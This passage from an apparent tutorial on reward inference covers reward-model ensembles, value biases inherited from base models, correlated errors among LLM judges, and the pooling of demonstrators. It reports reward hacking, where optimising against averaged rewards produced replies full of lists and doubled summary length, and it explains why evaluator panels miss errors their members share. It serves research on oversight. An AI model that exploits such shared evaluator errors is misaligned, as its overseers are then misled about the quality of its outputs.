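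Averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than averaging five that shared a seed. At the largest model size, the summaries chosen by the first group beat ordinary ones 90.0 per cent of the time, against 87.3 per cent for the second group and 85.3 per cent for a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the summaries. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used a language model that had not seen those comparisons, they found more cases in which further training against the reward made the texts worse. An evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models can therefore overestimate their quality.

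Rewards inferred with different seeds still shared some errors. When the team trained a language model to maximise the average of five helpfulness rewards, about half of its replies contained lists, compared with only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data. Training on just one of the rewards often had the same effect. Summaries also doubled in length. The rewards had extrapolated in the same way to texts unlike any in the comparisons, so these errors did not show up as disagreement between them.

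### Values inherited from the base model

Pretraining also affects which values a reward model expresses. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. They used each model to score every one-word answer in its vocabulary to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For the 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. For the 27 negative versions, about the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

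Those ten models came from different developers who used different data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both base models, using identical comparisons and settings. The same difference appeared and was widest at the start of training. In a run on 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed until about a third of the way through, then stabilised without closing. In a separate data set, removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The base models showed the same difference before any preference training.

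An analyst can test whether inferred rewards depend on the base model by refitting them on a different one. Several rewards fitted to the same comparisons, all on Gemma, may agree that people value love above freedom. Refitting on Llama would show whether the comparisons support that ranking. The test is still needed when the data set is large. With a third family, Qwen, the difference between base models remained after 100,000 comparisons. It was also still striking in another team's reward models after more than 630,000, though that team had used a training method that deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities. The evidence covers mostly one-word answers and two dimensions of value, so the amount of data needed for other values is unknown.

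Reward models trained from the same base model can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten reward models trained with the same data, settings and base model gave widely different scores to the same factual answer about who created Superman. Part of that spread may be meaningless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one question doesn't change its preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training penalty to pin down this constant before they combined scores. To find out whether two such rewards disagree, an analyst should compare how each ranks the answers to the same question, or how far apart each scores them.

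### An error that leaves no trace in the disagreement

If all the rewards contain the same error, comparing them with each other cannot reveal it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a short proof. Leaving aside constant offsets, write the score that evaluator j gives an option as

r_j = q + e_j

where q is the option's true quality and e_j is the evaluator's error. Now pick any quantity h that varies between options and averages zero. Add h to the quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error. Every score stays exactly as it was, and so does every difference between scores. The scores are therefore equally compatible with accurate evaluators and with evaluators that share the error h.

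In the earlier example, the traveller's true w was 1.5, but every model without scenery attributed an extra minute to safety and gave 2.5. Five analysts who all left out scenery would agree on 2.5, just as they would if 2.5 were the true value.

To see how misleading this can be, split each error into a part c that all J evaluators share and an independent part u_j of its own. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

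expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

where disagreement means the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Suppose there are five evaluators, the shared part has a standard deviation of 1 minute and the separate parts have one of 0.2. The scores typically lie about 0.18 minutes from their mean, while the mean itself is typically 1 minute from the truth. Adding more evaluators would not help.

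Choosing the option with the highest average score makes overestimation worse, because the search favours options that the evaluators overrate. The replies full of lists are an example. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, with normally distributed errors and v as the variance of the average error, the expected overestimate of the best of K options is at most √(2v ln K). For v = 1 and 32 options, this bound is 2.6 minutes.

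Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence about quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. But an anchor can be noisy. If the analyst asks the traveller how much he values safety and he overstates it, every inferred reward seems too low by the same amount, which looks like a shared error in the rewards. Using two anchors with unrelated errors solves this, because only real errors in the rewards show up consistently against both. Such pairs are hard to find, however. The two held-out reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

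### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Most evidence on shared errors comes from language models that judge other models' answers. These judges are only an analogue of inferred rewards, because they grade answers against a standard, whereas an inferred reward is a claim about what a person wants. They are useful here because researchers often have trusted labels and can use them to count the judges' errors. Nobody can do the same for a reward inferred from a real traveller, because the traveller's true reward is unknown.

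If n judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, no number of judges is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

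*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several panels on picking the better of two replies.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
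|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

Even unrelated judges would tend to fail on the same hard questions. To test whether this explained the correlation between judges' errors, Kohli grouped the questions by how much the human annotators disagreed and shuffled each judge's errors within each group. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty, measured this way, explains little of it. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Human annotators shared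 errors too, but less, with an effective number of 5.79 on the same questions. The human majority was sometimes narrow, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

More accurate judges were not more independent. The three frontier models in the table were right 92 per cent of the time, yet they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how hard the weaker models found each question barely changed the correlation among the frontier models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. In one case, models from Google and Writer with no publicly stated link gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. An analyst therefore can't rely on a list of known common ancestors to find out what her methods share.

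Treating such votes as independent can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs of replies, each pair with ten votes, and tested whether the judges favoured one kind of reply. In one category of questions, 28 per cent of the samples gave a significant result when they counted the votes as 1,000 independent observations but not when they counted each pair as one. The same mistake is easy to make with inferred rewards, because five methods applied to the traveller's ten journeys give five estimates from the same data.

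The effective number of judges describes the variance of an average, so 3.5 effective judges does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten. It can also rise while a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on up to a fifth of the pairs, choosing pairs where judges with a strong bias towards one position had backed the originally correct reply. The correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority was wrong more often. A few judges failing together can make a panel much less accurate without raising the average correlation.

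### When agreement reflects shared values

People often want the same things. If most travellers dislike danger, rewards inferred from their journeys should agree, and an analyst who distrusted all agreement would throw away good evidence. When demonstrators are similar, the analyst can also combine their records to get better estimates.

The travellers show when this helps. With ten journeys each, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.79. Averaging the two estimates reduces it to 0.56, but if the true weights differ by d, the average is wrong by d/2 for each person. Averaging has the lower expected squared error if

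d²/4 + 0.79²/2 < 0.79²

that is, if the weights differ by less than about 1.1 minutes. With 1,000 journeys each, the limit falls to about 0.11, because each record is then good enough alone. For the travellers with eight and two safe journeys, averaging gives w = 2, which would make both indifferent between the routes. Neither behaves like that.

Pooling can also resolve an ambiguity that no single record could. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) considers experts who share one reward but act in different environments or have different discount rates. One expert's complete policy determines the reward except for one free number per state, the freedom that potential shaping allows. A second expert adds another free number per state, but because both experts share the same reward, there is also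 one equation for every combination of state and action. If enough of these equations are independent, they fix the reward up to a constant. This is a condition on the rank of a matrix, which the analyst can check before collecting any behaviour.

The method can fail no matter how many experts she observes. If the state includes the weather, and the weather is unaffected by anyone's actions or anything else in the model, no set of choices can reveal how much the experts like sunshine. The method also requires her to know the experts' discount rates, transition probabilities and noise, and it is supported by proofs and numerical experiments, not by data on human behaviour.

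The result depends on assuming a shared reward, as in the earlier case of travellers with and without a river view. Suppose w + v = 3.39 for one traveller and w = 2.5 for another, whose safe route has no view. If they share a reward, v is 0.89, but these data cannot show whether they do, because some w and v will fit any two such estimates. A third traveller whose safe route has two units of scenery would provide a check. If he shares the reward, w + 2v should be 4.28 for him. If his journeys gave 2.5 instead, the three could not all share one reward under the assumed noise model. Pooling tests the assumption of shared values only when there are more equations than unknowns.

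### Results that would separate the explanations

If two travellers seem to agree that w exceeds 2, the analyst can first rerun the method with a wider prior and also test it on simulated travellers who disagree. Agreement that came from the prior will weaken under the wider prior and will also appear in the results for the simulated travellers, whereas agreement that came from shared values will persist, and the method will distinguish the simulated travellers.

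These checks do not rule out an error common to both fits, such as the missing scenery. To test for one, she needs choices that the travellers would make differently if the error were present. Suppose a model without scenery gives an inferred w of 2.5 for both travellers. She offers them a safe route that takes 2 minutes longer than the fast one, avoids one unit of risk and has no better view. If w really is 2.5, the logit model predicts that each will take the safe route 62 per cent of the time. If w is 1.5 and the view accounted for the rest of the estimate, it predicts 38 per cent. Thirty journeys by each traveller would usually be enough to tell which value is right.

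If both travellers take the new route about 38 per cent of the time, they share values, since they care about safety and scenery to the same degree, but the conclusion that both inferred rewards supported is false. If one takes it 62 per cent of the time and the other 38, they want different things, and the earlier routes happened to make them look alike.
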